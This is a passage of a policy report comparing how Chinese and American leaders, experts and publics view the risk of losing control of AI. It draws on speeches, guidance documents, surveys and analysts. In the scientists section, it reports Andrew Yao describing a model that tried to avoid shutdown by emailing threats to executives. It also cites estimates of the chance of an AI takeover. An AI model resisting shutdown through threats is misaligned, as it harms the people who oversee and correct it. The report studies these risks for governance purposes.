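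### The top leadership

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists many of the earlier official statements. In July 2023, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. In November 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. A year later, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about reckless competition between countries, which he called a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

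At home, the leadership talked mostly about growth and self-reliance. In April 2025, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, a translation of the state media summary, Xi presses for better Chinese chips and software and for the use of AI in science. He also asks for new laws and risk monitoring.

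The warnings became more explicit in 2026. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* dates a warning by Xi about "loss of control" to June. The warning probably comes from an article that he published on 1 June in Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal. If so, it was already four months old, because Qiushi (2026) identifies the article as a speech that Xi gave on 30 January, at a Politburo session on future industries. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi was then discussing future technologies in general. The *Forum* is a set of short analyses published after that summer's AI conference in Shanghai.

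On 24 June, Premier Li Qiang, China's second most senior official, told an international business meeting in Dalian that the risks of "losing control of technology" were increasingly prominent. He added that there could be serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos*.

Xi spoke to China's leading scientists on 8 July. HK01's *習近平：中國正從全球科技參與者、貢獻者向開拓者、引領者轉變* has a summary taken from the state news agency Xinhua, which is mostly about self-reliance, funding and turning research into products. Towards the end, Xi asked for better risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response in science and technology. He also called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats that phrase as an escalation from saying AI might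 go wrong to saying it is going wrong.

Xi's most important statement came on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the second of his four recommendations called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, he asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

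In the speech, Xi did not say what losing control would look like or mention superintelligence. Immediately after the passage on human control, he objected to countries that overstretch national security in AI, a complaint that Chinese officials usually direct at American export controls. MIRI's memo quotes the passage on human control but not this objection. Xi also encouraged open-source AI and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Two days later, China News Service's *习言道｜人工智能向何处去？* (2026), a state media commentary, took its headline from a different eight-character phrase in the speech, meaning roughly "for good and for the benefit of humanity". It mentioned loss of control (*shikong*) only near the end.

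### Spies and diplomats

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy service, warned in August 2025 that "poisoned" AI training data could mislead public opinion. In mid-September 2026, the head of the service published an article with a much broader warning, that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reports that the warning caught the Trump administration's attention, and that one unnamed American official thought it accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Nobody outside the two governments can check that judgement. But the author's position matters, because a spy service would do much of the monitoring that MAIM requires and probably some of the sabotage.

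In the same week, the Foreign Ministry responded to Anthropic's Amodei, who had also urged the United States and its partners, in his call for a slowdown, to keep democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible. The ministry said on Monday 14 September that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global governance of AI. The Los Angeles Times also quotes it accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". On Tuesday, however, the spokesman Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

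These statements are easier to reconcile than they look. The ministry was apparently complaining that Americans treat China as the threat, and a government could make that complaint whether or not it believed AI was dangerous. The "fearmongering" remark is therefore weak evidence either way.

### Guidance and binding rules

The most detailed Chinese official text on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. One body sets many of China's technical standards for AI, and the other handles computer emergencies. Research laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, helped write the framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyse version 2.0 in *How China Views AI Risks and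 What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

The framework covers nearly thirty risks. Its appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and calls for developers to build controls into the critical stages of an AI system so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the appendix suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", which would let an operator halt a system at once. These measures address roughly the same danger that worries Western researchers. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

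The document also refers to losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from an AI how to make them. In that case the AI would be doing what its user asked, so counting mentions of loss of control in Chinese documents would exaggerate the concern about runaway AI.

Version 2.0 does not require any developer to install a circuit breaker. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and some evidence supports them. Four months after version 1.0, the standards body published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of the listed standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, the body invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks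 by a system's intelligence, use and scale of use. But labelling has little to do with loss of control, and Sheehan and Singer say China has made binding AI rules so far mainly to control politically sensitive content.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt research that developers keep to themselves. Chinese developers do go through an official process before releasing advanced models, which the Los Angeles Times compares to the looser framework that the Trump administration came to support in the summer of 2026. A check before release would catch some dangerous systems, but not an intelligence recursion inside a laboratory, which could go wrong before there was anything to release.

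China revised its national emergency plan in 2025 to mention AI security incidents. Xi's repeated calls for emergency response systems in July 2026 suggest he thought more work was needed.

| Document | Date | Status | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Little; mainly content and public services |
| Labelling standards | In force by October 2025 | Binding | Nothing |
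| Safety framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance | Final human decision, circuit breakers |
| Xi's Shanghai speech | 17 July 2026 | Statement of aims | Calls for laws, monitoring and emergency systems |
| Safety framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Guidance | Updated risk categories and recommended safeguards |

In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says China places modest requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules about what companies can publish.

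### Scientists and companies

Several of China's most senior AI scientists fear losing control in the strong sense. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, spoke in June 2025 of "existential risks" from large language models. He described a model that had tried to avoid being shut down by emailing threats to company executives. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In September 2026, he wrote that the danger was growing by the day. Both men have semi-official standing because they help lead China's AI safety institute.

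State media have given such views some space. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, asked Zeng why safety should come first. The editors added that the views were not necessarily China Daily's.

Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three other scientists, who are worried in different ways. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain and improve themselves, and he signed the 2023 letter. By 2025, he preferred to speed up defences, arguing for stronger shields rather than a blunter spear. His academy has produced fairly little safety research. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that safety and capability should advance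 at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. He was referring to the difficulty of controlling neural networks, and his examples included deepfakes. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

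Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists are not always about runaway AI. In April 2026, Yao and his colleague Zhang Ya-Qin met Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in London. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that they issued a statement about cyberattacks and biological misuse, in which they warned that groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

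There is less evidence about companies. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that many Chinese firms agree that AI needs regulation. But several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run them. A developer can use a one-click control on its own computers, but not on copies that other people have downloaded. Version 2.0 proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from open models, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Schaefer thinks Xi's July speech shows that China is not ready to give up open source, because open source may make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. According to Arcesati, press reports in 2026 suggested that China might restrict foreign access to its open models. She could not tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to stop know-how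 from leaking abroad.

### Scepticism, growth and the refusal to slow down

Many influential Chinese experts doubt that today's methods will produce AI powerful enough to escape human control. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, collected their views for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people exaggerate isolated successes. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and far from being real production tools. His agency guided the work on the safety framework. A leader who agreed with him would be unlikely to see loss of control as an urgent problem.

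This scepticism has limits as evidence. Some of it concerns waste more than technology, as when Xi asked officials in July 2025 whether every province needed to invest in AI and computing power. Zhu Songchun calls the field exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance. However, he directs a state-backed programme to build AGI by other means, so his doubts about language models do not extend to AGI. Fu reports a survey in which most experts took a negative view of developing large language models, but acknowledges that the data predate China's first chatbot. Almost all the quotations are from 2025 or earlier, before the models improved and Xi gave his warnings.

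Other experts expect AI to be important but don't expect breakthroughs to decide who wins. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a security conference in Chengdu in January 2026 that the AI race was a marathon with a blurred finish line. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that the country that spreads AI most efficiently through its economy will win, whoever makes the breakthroughs. Wu also thinks generative AI has built-in flaws that nobody can remove entirely, and he wants to measure and manage them so that banks and power companies will dare to use it. If he is right, making a breakthrough first brings only a small advantage, and China has less reason to fear either an American victory or an accident.

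Some Chinese scholars also reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons on which MAIM relies. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that the comparison hides the differences between the two technologies and reduces a world of many actors to a new Cold War. Officials who accepted that argument could take AI risk seriously and still find a doctrine of mutual sabotage misguided.

Government policy still favours growth. Under its AI+ plan, the government wants AI used throughout the economy, partly to counter falling prices and an ageing population. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in words and practice. In September 2026, China's leaders rejected American calls to slow down. Wang says they saw a slowdown as an attempt by the United States to assert its technological dominance. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy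 in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right thing to propose to China. She would start with smaller steps, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity.

Chinese leaders could have refused even if they feared losing control of AI. By most accounts, China was behind in September 2026, and in the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that is behind and moderately worried also races if its rival does.

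### Human control and the Party's control

Arcesati notes that "controllable" has long been a standard word in Chinese AI policy, and that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for Chinese technology. An official who says that AI must be controllable may be thinking about censorship or American chips rather than the risk of losing control of AI.

An AI could threaten the Party while obeying its users, for example by helping dissidents to organise or by answering questions about forbidden subjects. China's existing content rules address this danger. An AI that obeyed nobody would threaten everyone, including the Party. Sheehan and Singer connect the two dangers by listing, among the Party's fears, that AI might escape human control and therefore the Party's control. The article by the head of the spy service seems to make the same connection, though the Los Angeles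 Times describes it as concerned with the Party's rule.

Even a selfish fear of this kind could make the Party cautious, since a party that wants to stay in power has good reason to keep its own laboratories from creating something it cannot control. The effect on China's behaviour abroad is less clear. The Party would have as much to fear from an American superintelligence that obeyed Washington as from one that obeyed nobody, so evidence that an American project was safe would do little to reassure it. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that the Party would not welcome an uncontrollable AI, but he calls it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would therefore want to negotiate an international solution, especially from a position of weakness.

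Some Chinese writing uses a still broader idea of human control. Arcesati cites an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's Shanghai speech, in which control includes preserving human judgement and power. The framework raises a related concern, that relying on AI could erode people's ability to learn and create. A society could lose control in this sense even if every machine did exactly what its users asked, so circuit breakers would not prevent it.

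### How analysts read the evidence

Some analysts think China's concern is real and growing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in September 2026 that China was increasingly worried about loss of control, citing a growing number of mentions in official speeches and documents. He said China was watching American incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in very closely. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes the investor Kevin Xu, who sees more similarities than differences between the two countries on AI safety. MIRI argues that China has signalled a willingness to cooperate since at least 2017. But MIRI campaigns for a halt, so it has reason to hope this is true, and a list of encouraging statements doesn't show how much Chinese leaders were also saying about growth.

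Sheehan and Singer, who take a more moderate view, think Chinese experts have begun to do detailed work on risks that officials had mostly treated symbolically, but that development still comes first. They also think version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese readers, because earlier guidance had led to Chinese standards and because the regulator launched the document at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. This counts against the idea that the document was for show. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, was more pessimistic, suggesting in September 2026 that having few guardrails on AI probably suited both Xi and Trump.

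Others see diplomatic positioning in the same statements. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, reads the July conference as an appeal to developing countries that fear exclusion from the AI economy. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) that defining AI risk has itself become a contest, in which countries and companies promote accounts that suit their interests. Her argument applies equally to China. Lu noticed that safety, once a dutiful line at the end of leaders' speeches, had become more prominent, but leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

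The positioning argument is weakest for the scientists. Logogram points out that most of their remarks were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms and often to all-Chinese audiences, which makes it unlikely that they were meant to deceive foreigners. Some scientists may still exaggerate to appear far-sighted, and Chinese experts rarely contradict the Party in public. But they can speak more freely on subjects where the leadership has not settled its view, which apparently included loss of control before 2026.

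Analysts have given nearly opposite explanations of why China's leaders would want to talk about AI safety. Lu wrote in July that China's models were approaching the frontier and that its leaders wanted the credibility that comes with taking shared dangers seriously. Chan linked China's greater willingness to discuss an agreement to its apparently falling behind. Each could be right about the moment they described. But if China would have reason to talk about safety whether it was catching up or falling behind, its position in the race cannot explain much of the change between 2024 and 2026, and the arrival of more capable and less obedient models becomes a more likely cause.

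## What American leaders say and how wide the gap looks

As Chinese leaders warned about loss of control more and more often, the American government went from moderate concern to indifference and then partly back. An election caused the shift to indifference. A new model and a public quarrel with the heads of the AI companies, both within about six months, caused the partial return to concern.

### From Biden to Trump

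President Biden signed an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and his administration founded an AI Safety Institute. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2026), first lists terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or bioweapons, military AI that might set off a war by mistake, and automated trading that might crash a market. He then turns to loss of control, "looking further ahead" to a powerful AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend and gravely harms humanity. His answer to this more distant danger was talks with China while both countries kept competing, and he says he worked hard to keep America in the lead.

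Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in 2025, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. His administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) found the administration fairly sceptical about AGI and superintelligence and more concerned with keeping American AI products dominant around the world, though it still talked of a race that only one country could win. Its doubts that superintelligence is coming give it little reason to fear losing control of it.

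The AI companies noticed the change. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worry about AI risk had peaked in 2023 and 2024. He blamed the decline on some of the least sensible voices of that time, whose sensational language he thought had made a backlash inevitable.

### The alarm over Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers might use AI against American banks on a large scale. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Mythos challenged the administration's hands-off approach and seems to have frightened officials into opening a dialogue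 with China. By the end of the summer, parts of the administration supported a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models.

Most of this alarm was about misuse rather than loss of control. A thief who robbed a bank with the help of Mythos would be using an AI that followed instructions.

Some officials did have runaway AI in mind. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent that described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. That effort is better evidence of concern than the warning about banks, because it was not part of a speech. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren also describe a visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April to talk about loss of control. They went as private researchers, but Kelly has served on the National Security Council staff and Beall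 has worked on AI at the Pentagon.

### The quarrel of September 2026

Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and Altman agreed. On 14 September, President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to the Los Angeles Times, he also called the growing fears a "hoax" and said that the only protection anyone needed from runaway AI was a strong and smart president.

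These posts show a different kind of indifference from that of 2025. Trump now seemed to think that AI could decide the contest with China, but he still did not accept that the winner might be unable to control what it had built. A leader with those beliefs fears domination by a rival, which is one of the two motives that MAIM relies on.

Congressional leaders made similar arguments. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for technology, said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, a preference that assumes the robots would obey the country that built them.

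Other legislators from both parties disagreed. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. In the House, some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Neither effort looked likely to succeed soon. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identified the president's opposition as an obstacle to consensus.

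The people who know the technology best were much more worried than the people in charge. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

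Paul Christiano is an even clearer case, because he worked for the government as head of safety at CAISI until 2026. He also helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build as fast and as easily as they can. He expects the risk to stay very high even with realistic precautions, and thinks developers should probably slow down now. A foreign intelligence service that studied the views of America's official experts in 2026 would have learned very little about the president's views.

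Trump's officials also disagreed over whether to negotiate with China at all, according to the Los Angeles Times, and senior officials doubted whether anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the American government does see AI as risky but puts competition first whenever it is thinking about China. If she is right, the administration could look concerned about AI when it discusses banks but not when it discusses China.

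### Oversight without binding rules

Within weeks of the "hoax" posts, Trump had accepted some oversight. In late September, he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord under which auditors inside and outside the companies would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). On 4 October, he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. In mid-October, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he conceded that AI development needs watching.

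The task force's name can mislead because "super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general, and Trump has told government departments to use it in official documents. In November, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" in a post that The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* quotes in full. The post was about states that could get rich from data centres, so it does not show that he wants a system far beyond human ability.

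Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says it is considering mandatory reporting of incidents. He also rejects the idea that an AI's independence could excuse its maker: "If your product does that, you are responsible." This is a reasonable position on liability, and it fits the belief that a careful developer will keep control, because it treats a rogue agent as a faulty product that its maker can repair. It would do little to reassure an official who expected an AI to escape permanently.

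Trump's view had softened slightly by 19 November, when he spoke at a summit in Shenzhen. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* reports that he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", said people must watch it carefully, and promised to block any regulation that would stifle it.

Congress may change more than the president has. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, finds that members of both parties favour compulsory risk rules for frontier developers, and lists proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. Even Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. According to VOA's *US, China leaders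 agree on human control of military SI*, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control. But Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto, so an unconcerned president could still block such bills.

### Studies that compare the two elites

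The most direct comparison is *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), which collects public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", followed a similar procedure in English, and gave priority to officials, senior academics and people at leading AI companies.

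Experts in both countries have worried about intelligence explosions and about AI that escapes human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would lead to catastrophe by default. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. In the United States, Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserved attention. Four senators were more cautious and wanted committees to define AGI first. The main difference was that the Chinese documents also included concerns about users producing text that undermines socialism.

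Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were almost certain to find concern on both sides and could not tell how common it was. They say their approach was subjective and not comprehensive. The Chinese statements about danger come from scientists and standards writers, while most of the American ones come from members of Congress and witnesses at hearings. Another American example, a framework by Mitt Romney and three other senators, is about enemies and terrorists who might use AI to make weapons.

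*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, draws on fourteen rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Xiao Qian writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns whatever their politics, and Sun Chenghao counts loss of control among the problems neither country can solve alone. This evidence is also fairly weak, because people who spend years in such talks are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

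Lu Chuanying, another contributor, compares the two countries' AI strategies rather than their fears. He thinks the United States concentrates its resources on ever more capable models, while China treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. He sees the American approach as more likely to produce breakthroughs and the Chinese one as more stable and controllable. A government following China's approach would have less reason to expect a sudden loss of control at home, and might well see the danger in America more easily.

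In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 60.7% thought it would not develop safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Among particular dangers, surveillance concerned the students most, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed the same year agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The two surveys' questions were too different for a comparison, but the Harvard figure does not suggest that young American elites were especially frightened.

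For a 2026 survey, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expect domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and that the experts consider a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement. The results do not separate experts by country, so they cannot measure the gap between American and Chinese views. No study has asked decision-makers, or even comparable experts, in both countries the same questions about losing control of AI.

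### The gap by group

In the table, "security officials" includes Bessent, because he has spoken for the administration on AI risk.

| Group | US: stated concern | US: action | China: stated concern | China: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top leader | Called fears a "hoax" in September 2026; admitted "bad elements" by November | Voluntary accord and a task force | Wants AI "always under human control" | Has called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems |
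| Security officials | Attacks on banks; rogue agents as faulty products | Monitor risks; may require incident reports | Spy chief says runaway AI threatens Party control | Little on public record |
| Legislators | Divided, with more concern after the 2026 elections | Many bills, no federal safety law | Follow the leadership | Xi has asked for new laws |
| Scientists | Some see a takeover as about as likely as not if developers hurry | Testimony, lectures, open letters | Some fear human extinction | Lead a safety institute; test models for dangerous abilities |
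| Firms | Several heads want a coordinated slowdown | Signed the accord and kept competing | Many accept regulation but say less about runaway AI | Helped write guidance; several publish model weights |

The greatest difference is in the top row. Scientists resemble each other far more, which suggests that the gap is mainly between politicians.

The table leaves out American states, some of which have gone further than Washington. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from a security policy centre in Geneva, points out that California's law SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including those involving loss of control. China's binding rules contain little on the subject. California therefore imposes a legal duty of a kind that Xi has so far only called for, even though the American president dismissed the danger.

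### Is America the fearful side?

Discussions of AI rivalry often assume that the United States worries about losing control of AI and that China does not. In 2024, a fair amount of evidence supported this. Biden had issued his executive order on AI, the heads of American AI companies had testified to the Senate about threats to humanity, and many influential Chinese experts doubted that today's methods would lead to anything dangerous. Even in 2025, analysts could argue that China was hardly trying to build AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as obsessed with AGI and China as pursuing several other goals.

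But concern in Washington was never as strong as the assumption implies, since Sullivan put runaway AI last and the senators wrote mostly about misuse. By late 2026, the two top leaders had also reversed positions in their public statements. Xi asked governments in July to prevent loss of control, and two months later Trump dismissed the fear of it. The reversal is limited to the two leaders. China's measures on loss of control are mostly guidance, and America still has the most outspoken company heads and, from January, a more worried Congress.

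It is also harder to assume that China is indifferent to AGI. Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept, but ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that the new Five-Year Plan does, and that it treats AGI as separate from large general-purpose models. In Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the head of Alibaba calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. If Chinese leaders now agree with him, they have more reason both to fear losing control and to want to be first.

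Both governments refuse to slow down alone. Beijing rejected the American calls for a slower pace as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Johnson rejected new rules because China would benefit. Officials who worry about AI reach the same conclusion. In November, Bessent said staying ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Anthropic wants everyone to slow down, but its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, expressed the saviour premium when she told a forum in September, "You cannot do safety from second place."

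*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) starts from this refusal. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would keep developing AI and would reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. This would require no trust or treaty, but each government would have to believe that its own systems are dangerous, so the proposal would be weakest in the country whose leader does not believe this.

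Which country's leader was more worried in late 2026 also matters for the race. American companies had a narrow lead, according to the Stanford index that ChinaFile cites. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, moderate fear reduced the risk of disaster when the leading state had it, but not when the trailing state did. If the leaders meant what they said, the more worried one was in China, the trailing state. A trailing state that fears losing control is also the most likely to carry out a threat of sabotage, so American officials who assume that China does not care about that risk could misjudge how it would react to an American breakthrough.

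## Public opinion on AI risk in the United States and China

Ordinary Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than ordinary Americans, but they are not necessarily less afraid of losing control of it. Pollsters have asked separately whether AI does more good than harm, whether it makes people nervous, and whether it could escape control or threaten humanity, and one person can consistently say yes to all three. The data comparing the two countries are good on benefits, fair on nervousness and poor on loss of control.

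### Benefits and nervousness

Every year the pollster Ipsos asks people in about thirty countries whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The 2025 round surveyed 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, an essay on Chinese enthusiasm for AI, reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. In the 2022 round the figures were 78% and 35%, so the gap has stayed above 40 points while chatbots became common in both countries.

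The essay takes its figures from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's HAI institute. Ipsos supplied the 2025 data for China, but the data may not appear in Ipsos's own published reports, which would make them harder to check.

Ipsos also found that fewer than half of Chinese respondents said AI products made them nervous, compared with 52% worldwide. North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited. Nervousness and optimism can rise together. Between 2024 and 2025, the worldwide share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%, and the share who were nervous also rose.

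Much of the American unease is about work. In 2025, 67% of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs rather than create them, and only 33% thought it would improve their own job. Chinese respondents were more hopeful about both. Americans who fear for their jobs may have no opinion about losing control of AI, so nervousness about AI is weak evidence of concern about that risk.

For a 2025 study, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about their use of AI and their trust in it. More than 80% of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work, and about as many trusted it. Worldwide, 58% used it regularly. In most North American and European countries, about half used it and between 40% and 48% trusted it. People can trust a program to summarise a document and still think a far more capable one would be dangerous.

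### Loss of control and danger to humanity

The newest survey to ask about these dangers in both countries is in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of attitudes to military AI. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and the United States. Respondents said how far they agreed that more decision-making by AI risks a loss of control over people's lives, and that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

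Comparable data therefore exist, but they are hard to interpret. Someone might feel a loss of control over their life because an algorithm refused them a loan. The statement about humanity is closer to the danger that MAIM's supporters have in mind, although it would also cover terrorists using AI to make a disease. Jungherr and colleagues combine the answers to both statements with answers about unemployment and voter manipulation into one score for perceived risk. They use this score to explain support for military AI, and their main analysis does not compare how worried people in each country are.

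Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what people would give up for safety. In December 2025 they surveyed people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Each respondent then saw nine pairs of invented proposals and chose the better one in each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

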